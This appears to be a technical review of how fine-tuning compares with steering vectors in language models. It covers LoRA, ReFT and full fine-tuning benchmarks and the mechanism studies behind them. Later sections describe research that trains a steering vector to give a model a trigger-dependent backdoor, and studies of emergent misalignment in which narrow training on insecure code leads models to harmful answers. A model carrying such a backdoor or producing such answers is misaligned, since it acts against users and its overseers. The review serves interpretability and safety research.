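Gradient descent can make a·x nearly constant without anyone asking for it. Consider one linear layer with output y = Wx. Let xᵢ be its input on training example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the direction in which a small change to y raises the loss fastest. One step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ, so on a new input x the output changes by

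ΔW x = −η Σ gᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Each training example pushes the output for a new input against that example's gradient, in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. The output therefore doesn't change for an input perpendicular to every training input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) explains that the formula is exact for a whole run of plain gradient descent if each gᵢ, xᵢ and learning rate comes from the step at which it was used.

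In language models, activations are usually far from perpendicular, because they share a large common component. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* that nearly all tokens in a late layer of a small Qwen model had a positive cosine with the mean activation. The shared component generally grew during pretraining. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that in multilingual models, randomly chosen representations have average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages overlap most.

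Write the inputs as xᵢ = μ + uᵢ and x = μ + u, where μ is the shared mean, and assume for simplicity that the individual parts are perpendicular to μ. Then

xᵢ·x = ‖μ‖² + uᵢ·u

If ‖μ‖² is 90 and each individual part has squared length 10, the average cosine is 0.9 and every dot product lies between 80 and 100. All training examples therefore get nearly equal weights, whatever the new input is. As long as the gradients do not largely cancel,

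ΔW x ≈ −η‖μ‖² Σ gᵢ

which is the same vector for every x.

Whether the gradients cancel depends on the behaviour. Suppose half of n training prompts are harmful, with individual part s, and half are harmless, with individual part −s. Let the gradient be g₀ + g₁ on the harmful prompts and g₀ − g₁ on the harmless ones. One step then changes the output by

−ηn(90g₀ + 10g₁) on harmful prompts

−ηn(90g₀ − 10g₁) on harmless prompts

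If training makes all answers shorter, g₁ is close to zero and the shift is constant. If training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, g₀ may be close to zero, and the shift reverses direction between harmful and harmless requests. When both parts are present, the shared mean gives the common part nine times as much weight as the part that distinguishes the prompts. Early training should therefore favour a constant shift wherever one helps.

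Cao and colleagues use an exact form of the same split, in which one term is the mean input times the mean gradient and the other is everything else. They found that the shared mean was much weaker in gradients than in activations, so large shared activations alone don't guarantee a constant update. Their data came from pretraining, where different texts require different changes. Fine-tuning for a single behaviour may produce gradients that agree more.

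The argument also applies to the start of LoRA training. Because B begins at zero, the first step changes only B, and the output changes by −η Σ gᵢ(Axᵢ·Ax). A is still random, so the dot products are noisier, but they still contain the shared component. This component would explain why Gröger and colleagues found that even random LoRA weights produced fairly uniform shifts. If x is mostly μ, then BAx is mostly BAμ, whatever B and A contain.

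### Why the shift need not match a contrastive vector

The constant part of fine-tuning's first weight update points along −Σ gᵢ. If we instead train a vector added to the same layer's output, starting from zero, its first update points in the same direction, because Σ gᵢ is also the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector.

No such link exists for contrastive vectors, because they can include differences that later layers do not use. Suppose examples with and without a behaviour differ by 3 units along one axis and 1 unit along another, but only the second axis affects the output. The contrastive vector is (3, 1), while gradient descent moves along (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.32. Steering with (3, 1) works because it includes a component along the second axis, but most of the vector lies along the first axis, which fine-tuning does not change.

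Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) observed a mismatch of this kind in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, where they also found LoRA adapters that add nearly the same direction on unrelated texts. They trained vectors that let a model treat a meaningless codename as the name of a particular numerical function. Another way to get such a vector is to subtract the codename's activation from the real function's activation. The trained vectors had very low cosines with these differences, and retraining with another random seed gave a noticeably different vector. As with Braun's vectors, a low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

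The average activation change from fine-tuning can miss the useful direction. In six image generators trained with reinforcement learning, Meral and colleagues recovered 90.0–96.3% of the reward gains with fixed vectors fitted to reproduce the trained model's output. For a model trained to draw legible text, the fitted vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain, compared with 21.5% for the average activation change. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to that average kept 96% of their effect. On a reward based on human preferences, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. These results may not carry over to language models, but they are a reason not to rely on the average activation change alone.

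### From possible solutions to trained ones

A fixed vector can reproduce most of a fine-tuned model's gain even if fine-tuning made a different change. In the image models, the weight updates still produced a different shift for each input. To predict reweighting, a theory has to explain which solution training reaches when several would work.

The gradients partly indicate whether fine-tuning will reweight a mechanism or repurpose it. Let s be how active a direction is and r how strongly later layers respond to it, and suppose the behaviour's strength is r × s. If training can adjust both numbers directly, gradient descent changes s in proportion to r, and r in proportion to s. The change in s then affects the behaviour in proportion to r², and the change in r affects it in proportion to s². With r = 2 and s = 0.1, the change in activity contributes 400 times as much as the change in response,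 so the first step is almost entirely reweighting. Swapping the two values makes the first step almost entirely repurposing.

In this simple model, a steering experiment measures r. A strong response to steering means that gradient descent tends strongly to reweight the direction, which supports the forecast. But if s is also large, training will change the later layers' response as well, so measuring how active the direction is before training should improve the forecast. The backtracking result fits the case in which a direction is already active but later layers barely respond to it. The ratio of 400 to 1 is only an illustration, because a real model has many directions and layers that could change instead.

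Adila and colleagues provide some evidence that steering and fine-tuning begin in similar directions. Their Proposition 4.2 considers a simplified layer that learns an activation edit and a weight update together under a squared-error loss. Early in training, both changes are products of the same matrix of remaining errors with the layer's activations, so they can change the layer's output in the same directions. In a Llama model trained on a commonsense reasoning task, the leading directions of the two updates were closely aligned at three layers. But when the researchers forced the two changes into perpendicular directions, the resulting models often performed as well or better. Training therefore tends to produce the initial similarity, but the task does not require it.

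The first-order results also become less accurate as the changes grow. In the single-number MLP, raising the input from 1 to 2 has a predicted effect of 12 and a true effect of 18. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence is local and may not hold for large changes.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tested how much of a trained LoRA update's effect remains when the update is turned into a fixed vector. They calculated how a layer's activation starts to change as the update is gradually switched on, and averaged the result over prompts. This approximation has two sources of error. Curvature adds an error whose bound grows with the square of the update's strength, and averaging adds an error that is larger when the right shift varies more between prompts. In three models trained to use analogies, bullet points or archaic language, the derived vectors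 produced the intended styles 42.6% of the time, against 78.2% for the LoRA updates. Part of the gap may exist because the vectors acted at one layer and the LoRA updates at all of them. The best of the other steering methods reached 30.3%, so the derived vectors kept some of the effect of training.

Behaviour also responds linearly only to small edits. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scaled steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight updates up and down in two models. For all three, the log-odds of the target behaviour rose linearly at first and then levelled off, while the models became less able to produce coherent answers. The similar curves don't establish a shared mechanism, since quite different edits could level off in the same way.

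Long training can also change the balance between the constant and conditional parts of an update. In the example with harmful and harmless prompts, the common gradient g₀ shrinks as training corrects the error that all prompts share. The gradient g₁, which initially had a ninth of the weight, then accounts for more of each later step. A model could therefore look much like a steered one after a few dozen steps but depend mainly on conditional changes by the end of training.

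## Comparisons of task performance: steering vectors, ReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning

The theory doesn't settle how much of fine-tuning's effect a small activation edit can reproduce in practice, so researchers have trained activation edits and weight updates on the same tasks and compared the scores. If the edits scored far lower, fine-tuning would have to be doing something they cannot do, which would count against the steering-based prediction that fine-tuning will only reweight existing mechanisms. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because two different changes to a model can raise its accuracy by the same amount.

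### Small trained edits on standard benchmarks

*ReFT* made an early comparison of its method with LoRA, using Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On eight commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, ReFT averaged 80.2% accuracy while training parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total. LoRA trained 0.83% and reached 74.7%, and a LoRA variant called DoRA reached 78.1%. On four sets of arithmetic problems, LoRA did better than ReFT, scoring 46.9% to ReFT's 42.6%. ReFT edits the model's representations of only a few prompt tokens, and the paper suggests that the effect weakens over the long worked answers that arithmetic requires.

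The paper also compared ReFT with full fine-tuning. After instruction training, a GPT-4 judge preferred the answers of a ReFT-edited Llama-2-7B to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the fully fine-tuned version. Full fine-tuning scored slightly higher on a set of language-understanding tasks with the much smaller RoBERTa-base, at 85.6 compared with 84.2. Most of the competing scores came from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect how carefully each group tuned its method. The paper leaves open whether ReFT creates new causal pathways or changes the strength of existing ones.

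Adila and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks in reasoning, arithmetic and long-context processing. Their adapters edit the residual stream after every layer, a position they favour on theoretical grounds, and have at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. The table shows the difference between each method's average score and that of full fine-tuning.

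| Method | Trained parameters | Average gap to full fine-tuning, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter after each layer | 0.02–0.04% | within 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| LoRA | 0.26–0.45% | 2.2 points below to 0.8 above |
| One fixed vector per layer | 0.001–0.003% | 1.7 to 4.7 points below |
| ReFT | 0.02–0.04% | 2.8 to 10.9 points below |

ReFT may have done poorly partly because the researchers applied it at every layer, whereas the original method involves searching for the best layers. The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On ListOps, which requires evaluating long nested lists of operations, a Qwen model scored 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the adapter and only 65.3% with fixed vectors. On Winogrande, a test with two possible answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with fixed vectors (86.6%) than with full fine-tuning (86.4%).

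Some ties are weak evidence that the methods work equally well. In a small Gemma model, full fine-tuning and fixed vectors both scored 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, so they match because neither learned much. The main comparison also omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so a two-point gap could be a small or a large share of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The adapters also performed about as well as the alternatives in instruction training and reinforcement learning. After instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B won 11.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when trained with an adapter and 11.5% when fully fine-tuned, a difference well within the margin of error. With reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.2% to 84.7% with an adapter and to 81.5% with LoRA.

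Adila and colleagues also trained an adapter and LoRA together, forcing the two to write to perpendicular directions. They report gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, joint training scored 88.5%, which is 3.8 points above rank-8 LoRA (84.7%) but only 2.3 points above the adapter (86.2%). Joint training beat the better of the two methods in six of nine cases, by at most 2.3 points. If the two methods always made the same change, combining them should add nothing, so the gains are weak evidence that they differ. But joint training also uses more parameters than either method alone, and a rank-16 LoRA with about as many parameters scored 88.4% on BoolQ.

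### Trained vectors and contrastive vectors

The fixed vectors in these comparisons are trained vectors. Contrastive vectors, which make for a cheaper forecast, do much worse on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, report these scores, over 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen:

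| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| ReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | not tested |
| Trained vector, added at every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector, added at four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The trained vectors outscored ReFT, although ReFT can make every edit that a fixed vector can, so something other than the form of the edit must limit some of these scores. The training objective is a likely cause, since changing it moved the trained vectors' scores by up to 0.15. The strength used during training matters even more. In earlier results that Bao and colleagues cite, vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.072 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.663 for vectors trained at varying strengths, even though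 researchers tuned the strength of both kinds after training.

Steering vectors that score high on AxBench can make a model much worse at arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of a short set of arithmetic problems without steering, but only 4% with a trained vector applied at every token and 67% with one applied at four prompt tokens. When the prompt asked for the concept instead, the model solved 89%. A vector that reduces accuracy this much is probably changing far more than fine-tuning for the same concept would need to, though the study did not include weight updates for comparison.

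### Reinforcement learning for mathematics

Fixed vectors have come closest to matching the performance of full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning for mathematics. In this training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and solutions with correct final answers are made more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained seven models this way, once updating every weight and once updating only a single vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so its vectors contain 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's parameters.

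The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition and university-level problems. The last column is the vectors' gain divided by the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
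| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

The vectors did somewhat worse in a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 79.9% with vectors, 85.4% with rank-4 LoRA and 86.5% with full fine-tuning. LoRA's edit can differ from token to token, so some of the gain from fine-tuning seems to require an edit that depends on the input.

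The match has also been shown only for this training recipe, and vectors may not keep up with full fine-tuning under a stronger one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7% with vectors and 77.3% with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues list other groups' fully trained versions that reached 81% to 82%. They also list a Qwen model that reached 88.1% after distillation, which trained it to imitate the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

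*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained one vector per layer to imitate teacher models that had learned maths, science, coding or instruction following through reinforcement learning. On most tasks the vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's gain. They did much worse with teachers trained in other ways, and some runs collapsed. When the student's and teacher's outputs were already similar, vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well. As the gap widened, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. The vectors' success with reinforcement learning may therefore be due more to how little this kind of training changes a model than to anything true of fine-tuning in general.

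### What the trained vectors do

Vectors at every layer can work together, which makes it hard to trace what each one does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* therefore trains one vector at a single layer and keeps the rest of the model unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vector reached an average accuracy of 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for vectors at all layers and 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Vectors at most other layers reached between 35% and 40%.

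The last layer's vector raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some output tokens more likely and others less. Its main effect was to make solutions begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector made "Step" the more likely first word, and the effect was smaller.

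The vector one layer earlier works partly through the final layer's MLP and partly by acting directly on the output. It has little effect on attention patterns. In Qwen, it also makes the model more likely to produce procedural words, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. These changes may keep the model from ending its answer too soon. The vectors in the middle layers gave the largest gains, but how they work remains unclear.

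Many of the vectors also work in related models. In three model families, vectors trained on the base model gave the instruction-tuned model 55% to 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. Instruction tuning therefore left much of the later layers' response to these vectors intact, as reweighting requires. Vectors transferred less well from the base models to the maths-specialised Qwen models, giving 32% to 36% of the gain.

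### Does training amplify a latent skill?

Sinii and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning abilities that the base model already has. They infer this from the vectors' success, on the working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. That assumption doesn't hold in general, since Gröger and colleagues trained vectors that learned a lookup table with arbitrary entries. It is more plausible here, because a few hundred thousand numbers could store some facts but could hardly contain a new ability to solve unfamiliar maths problems.

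*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also provides more direct evidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 14.3% accuracy when its tokens were sampled at random according to their probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token raised this to 24.8%, and adding "To" to the prompt raised it by about another 10 points. Neither change involves training, yet together they produce about 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the most probable token by itself produced two thirds of the gain. Most of the gain from training these two models was therefore available without it. The rest could come from latent skill that is harder to bring out, or from new skill.

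The inference is less useful for predicting when steering vectors will suffice. Vectors recovered the entire gain from training in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at 0.3% accuracy, but only 68% of the gain in Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 3.9%. If accuracy before training measured latent skill, vectors should have had the most trouble with Qwen. Qwen probably scored so low because answers counted only in a particular format, which it rarely produced before training. A fair measure of latent skill would have to separate knowing the answer from formatting it correctly.

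Meral and colleagues selected 146 prompts on which an image generator had failed in all three attempts. Most required particular arrangements of objects. On a fourth attempt, the original model succeeded 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this by 64 percentage points, and fixed vectors achieved 98% of that increase. A skill can therefore be latent even if the model seldom shows it, although 15% is still well above zero.

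### What equal scores leave open

When fixed steering vectors perform as well as full fine-tuning on a task, the task evidently does not require extensive weight changes, but fine-tuning may still have changed the model in a different way than the vectors do.

Two models with equal average scores may solve different problems. If each solves 80% of a test, the overlap may be as small as 60% of the test. Meral and colleagues made a stricter comparison by looking only at images that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. The steering vectors succeeded on 91% of these for arrangements of objects and 75% for legible text. When the fine-tuned model tried again with different random noise, it succeeded on 93% and 72%. The vectors therefore reproduced the fine-tuned model's successes about as often as the fine-tuned model did. The language-model studies do not report this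 comparison, although it would be easy to make.

Even models that solve the same problems can do so through different directions. Cai and colleagues trained one set of vectors on a science test, then a second set perpendicular to the first at every layer, and so on up to eight. The first set reached 67.5% by itself and the eighth 62.0%. No activation shift can point along all eight. For perpendicular unit vectors d₁ to d₈ at one layer,

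cos²(Δ, d₁) + … + cos²(Δ, d₈) ≤ 1

where Δ is fine-tuning's activation shift. At least one of the eight must therefore have a cosine of 0.35 or less with the shift, however well it performs.

Such alternatives are not always available. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that perpendicular replacements at two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not perform as well as the original vectors. That experiment changed one layer at a time, which may leave fewer ways to reach the same result. The paper also reports that an early vector, once later layers had processed it, did not turn into the vector trained at a later layer. The two were nearly perpendicular, even though many of the layers gave similar accuracy.

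Cai and colleagues found that fixed steering vectors did poorly in the last few layers, while LoRA and full fine-tuning of the same layers still worked. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results, but adding the same number of parameters while keeping the strength constant did not. A vector added near the output has fewer layers after it to adapt its effect to the context than one added early. Successful weight updates near the output therefore probably make edits that a fixed vector cannot copy.

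This evidence gives weaker support to a forecast that uses contrastive vectors. A trained vector is fitted using the task's examples or rewards, so finding it requires much of the training whose result it is supposed to predict. Training can also find directions that a simple difference of averages misses, as it did in the image generators. A contrastive experiment could therefore fail and lead to the wrong forecast even where some constant shift is nearly sufficient.

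### LoRA and full fine-tuning can differ at equal accuracy

Researchers often study LoRA because it is cheaper, then draw conclusions about fine-tuning in general. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, give reasons for caution. They compared the weight matrices of both kinds of model using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

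W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term projects the input onto the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ and outputs it along uᵢ. The terms with the largest singular values affect the output most. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that has low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten largest terms of each matrix in RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks, and in Llama models trained on code, maths or instructions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder and mostly made small adjustments to existing terms. LoRA produced many intruders, at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B, but they disappeared at rank 2,048 on the maths task. The RoBERTa models trained with LoRA had the same accuracy as the fully fine-tuned ones, so the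 difference could not be detected from accuracy.

The low rank probably explains much of this. Suppose an update has a total size of 8, measured as the square root of its summed squared singular values, and the original matrix's tenth-largest singular value is 5. A rank-1 update has a single singular value of 8, which can bring a new singular vector into the top ten. If an update of the same total size is spread evenly over 1,024 singular values, each is only 0.25, too small to displace any of the top ten.

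The intruders also affect behaviour. Reducing their singular values after training restored much of the models' ability to predict ordinary text and only slightly lowered accuracy on the new task. Much of what the intruders do is therefore a side effect of training. LoRA models still forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones overall, although some choices of learning rate and scaling reversed this.

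An intruder dimension is not necessarily a new mechanism in the sense used here. It can be a new mixture of many directions that the original matrix already handled weakly, which would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that LoRA amplifies directions the matrix contains but does not emphasise. It may also write to a direction that later layers already use. Conversely, full fine-tuning could build a new mechanism from small adjustments to many matrices without producing any intruder dimensions.

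Much of the evidence for constant activation shifts comes from LoRA, including Gröger and colleagues' finding that the mean shift accounts for most of the squared norm. Full fine-tuning may spread its changes differently, so forecasts based on steering should be scored separately for each method.

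## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Performance scores cannot show what fine-tuning did inside a model, so some researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and measure how their activations differ. If the difference is nearly the same vector everywhere, and adding that vector to the original model produces the fine-tuned behaviour, fine-tuning did roughly what a steering vector does.

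### Out-of-context reasoning

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind in their study of out-of-context reasoning, where a model uses facts that its training examples only implied. For example, a model trained to predict the outputs of an unnamed function can sometimes describe the function in words, although no training example did so. This looks like a hard case for steering vectors, because the model seems to have worked out what the function is.

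The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- **Risky or safe behaviour.** The model learns always to pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that don't label the options. The test asks about its attitude to risk.
- **Risk backdoor.** The model learns to choose riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test asks whether it has such a backdoor.
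- **Locations.** The model learns distances and directions between other cities and one with a codename, such as "City 12345". The test asks for the city's real name and for other facts about it.
- **Functions.** The model learns to predict the outputs of a numerical function whose name is six random letters. The test asks for a description in words or code.

Rank-64 LoRA adapters were trained on the MLPs only, either in every layer or in a single one. On the risk task, single-layer adapters somewhere between layers 20 and 30 did as well as LoRA on all layers. On the function and location tasks, all-layer LoRA almost completely failed the test, while single-layer LoRA had some success, probably because the smaller adapter overfitted less. The best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for a codename that stood for Tokyo, and 2 for the function 3x + 2.

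Next they recorded the vector that the best adapter added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. On the three tasks without a backdoor, almost all pairs of these vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, so the vectors didn't have to be nearly parallel.

However, the absolute cosine ignores length and sign. If an adapter adds 5b at one token, 0.1b at another and −2b at a third, every pair of these updates has an absolute cosine of 1. For rank-one LoRA, where the update is b(a·x), the measurement shows that the updates share one direction b, but not that a·x is constant across tokens.

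Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector is a better test of that. Wang and colleagues extracted such vectors by taking the first principal component of the added vectors (the direction in which they vary most) and by averaging them after scaling each to unit length. On the functions task, both kinds produced out-of-context reasoning when added at early layers, but less consistently than the adapter, and they generalised worse. The variation that the extraction removed was therefore probably useful.

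Some of the extracted vectors also had a recognisable meaning. With the logit lens, the vector for safe behaviour at layer 22 gave "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but the Tokyo vector gave only meaningless fragments.

Finally, the researchers trained steering vectors from scratch with the model frozen. These matched or beat LoRA on every task except the backdoor. But the researchers added the vectors only at chosen positions, which were the last token before the answer for risk and the codename for functions and locations, whereas the LoRA adapters acted on every token. The comparison therefore shows that one vector is enough when someone has already chosen where to add it.

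Wang and colleagues offer a loose hypothesis to explain these results. The original model already represents concepts such as risk or Tokyo, and many of its circuits use those representations. Both LoRA and vector training push the activations toward them. Once the later layers process "City 12345" as Tokyo, the model can answer questions about the city's food or history, even though it was trained only on distances. If this is right, fine-tuning only reweighted mechanisms the model already had.

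*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to write insecure code and models trained on a game in which they must get the user to say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers in which a model showed awareness of its trained behaviour.

| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
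|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 update in one layer can write in only one direction, so steering with the extracted vector mainly tests whether the strength along that direction has to vary between tokens. Scores fell by at most 0.09, which suggests that the strength hardly has to vary on these tasks. But some of the questions are easy for a steering vector. One asks for a one-word answer on whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and a vector that merely makes the word "insecure" more likely would pass.

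### What "the same direction" can mean

The results on codenames make it difficult even to check whether fine-tuning uses the steered direction. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious contrastive vectors, such as the average activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345", although the contrastive vectors also worked well on the test questions in early layers. A vector trained for one function was no closer to that function's contrastive vector than to those for other functions.

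Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for the same function, changing only the random seed, and these also differed in direction. If two runs of the same training fail a test for "the same direction", there is little reason to expect a steering vector from the original model to pass it.

One possible reason is that each vector contains a part that later layers do not use, left over from its random starting point. Each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and the training did not use weight decay, which would have shrunk components that don't affect the loss. If training adds the same vector of length L to two perpendicular starting vectors, and L is also perpendicular to both, the results have

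cosine = L² / (L² + 1)

This is 0.5 when L is 1 and 0.96 when L is 5. The vectors' starting values can therefore explain a low cosine only if training moved the vectors a short distance.

Alternatively, the vectors may really work through different directions, like the eight perpendicular sets that Cai and colleagues trained on a science test. Fine-tuning would then have no single direction to reweight, and which one it uses would depend partly on chance.

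So "the same direction" can mean that two vectors point the same way (the geometric sense) or that later layers respond to them in the same way (the functional sense). The specific forecast fails for these codenames in the geometric sense, at least when the fine-tuning consists of training a vector, but it could still be right in the functional sense. Researchers could test this by adding each vector to the codename and comparing the activations a few layers later. If both have turned into something like the activation for London by then, they use the same representation. Researchers would have to compare the activations before the model's answer is fixed, because after that any two vectors that produce the same answer would count as the same and the forecast could not fail.

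Bozoukov and colleagues found vectors that differ in both direction and effect. They trained the same Qwen model on risky choices and, separately, on insecure code. Cosines between the vectors for the two tasks ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and vectors from one task scored only 0.10 to 0.22 on the other. The risk vectors still scored at least 0.92 after the researchers removed the insecure-code directions from them. Fine-tuning did not activate a general direction for describing one's own behaviour, so if someone had found such a direction by steering and predicted that training would use it, the prediction would have been wrong.

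### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector that gave a model a backdoor. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, and the model made risky choices when the trigger was present and safe choices when it was not. The vector worked even though a backdoor requires different behavior on different prompts, which seems to rule out steering. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the training task.

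Their tentative explanation involves attention. At the last token, an attention head compares a query q with a key kⱼ for each earlier token j. The higher the score q·kⱼ, the more of that token's value vector the head copies. If we ignore normalisation, adding v to the stream changes the query by W_Q v, where W_Q is the head's query matrix, and the score becomes

(q + W_Q v)·kⱼ = q·kⱼ + (W_Q v)·kⱼ

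The extra term is large only for tokens whose key matches W_Q v. If the trigger has such a key and its value vector happens to point toward risk, the head copies a push toward risk only when the trigger is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

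The frozen model can therefore supply a condition that the vector lacks, so conditional behaviour does not prove that fine-tuning made a conditional edit. It is less clear whether this counts as reweighting. The later layers responded as they always had, but the original model had no mechanism for acting on this trigger, only a chance alignment between the trigger and risk. The result also doesn't establish that LoRA worked the way the vector did, because the cosine comparison left out the backdoor adapters. Neither method produced out-of-context reasoning here, since the models did worse than the original when asked whether they had a backdoor.

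### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that follows narrow training. After fine-tuning on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A steering vector would be a natural explanation, because the same push toward malice on every prompt would affect answers about money as well as cars.

Vectors taken from single-layer LoRAs only partly reproduce this. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, training a LoRA adapter on one layer with insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Adding the adapter's average shift to the original model also produces misaligned answers. But matching the adapter's level of misalignment takes 20 to 150 times the average shift, and the answers are then less coherent than the adapter's. At a late layer, the shift was very uniform across tokens but produced no misalignment, so uniformity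 alone is weak evidence that a shift affects the model's behavior.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, got much larger effects. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and averaged the resulting shift in activations over 6,000 coding requests. They added three times this average to the original models' activations at a few layers, during the prompt and the start of the answer. The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful answer to requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark.

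| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with shift added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering with the vector derived from fine-tuning produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning itself. In Gemma and Llama, steering raised the rate of harmful answers on this benchmark, but fine-tuning did not. The vector exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning instead of reproducing it. In Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers added the shift from fine-tuning at four neighbouring layers. Each layer's shift already includes changes from the layers before it, so the additions accumulate, and the total push is probably closer to twelve times the real shift than to three times.

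In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% when the researchers added the average shift at its original size, 37.4% at 2.5 times that size, and zero at five times, where almost all the text was incoherent. At its original size, the average shift therefore accounts for very little of the fine-tuned model's 19.8% rate. The average may be too small because it comes from coding requests and leaves out the answers. Meral and colleagues found something similar in an image generator trained on human preferences, where lengthening the average shift to match a fitted vector recovered 87% of the fitted vector's gain. But a vector that has to be many times longer than the real shift is weak evidence about how the fine-tuned model works.

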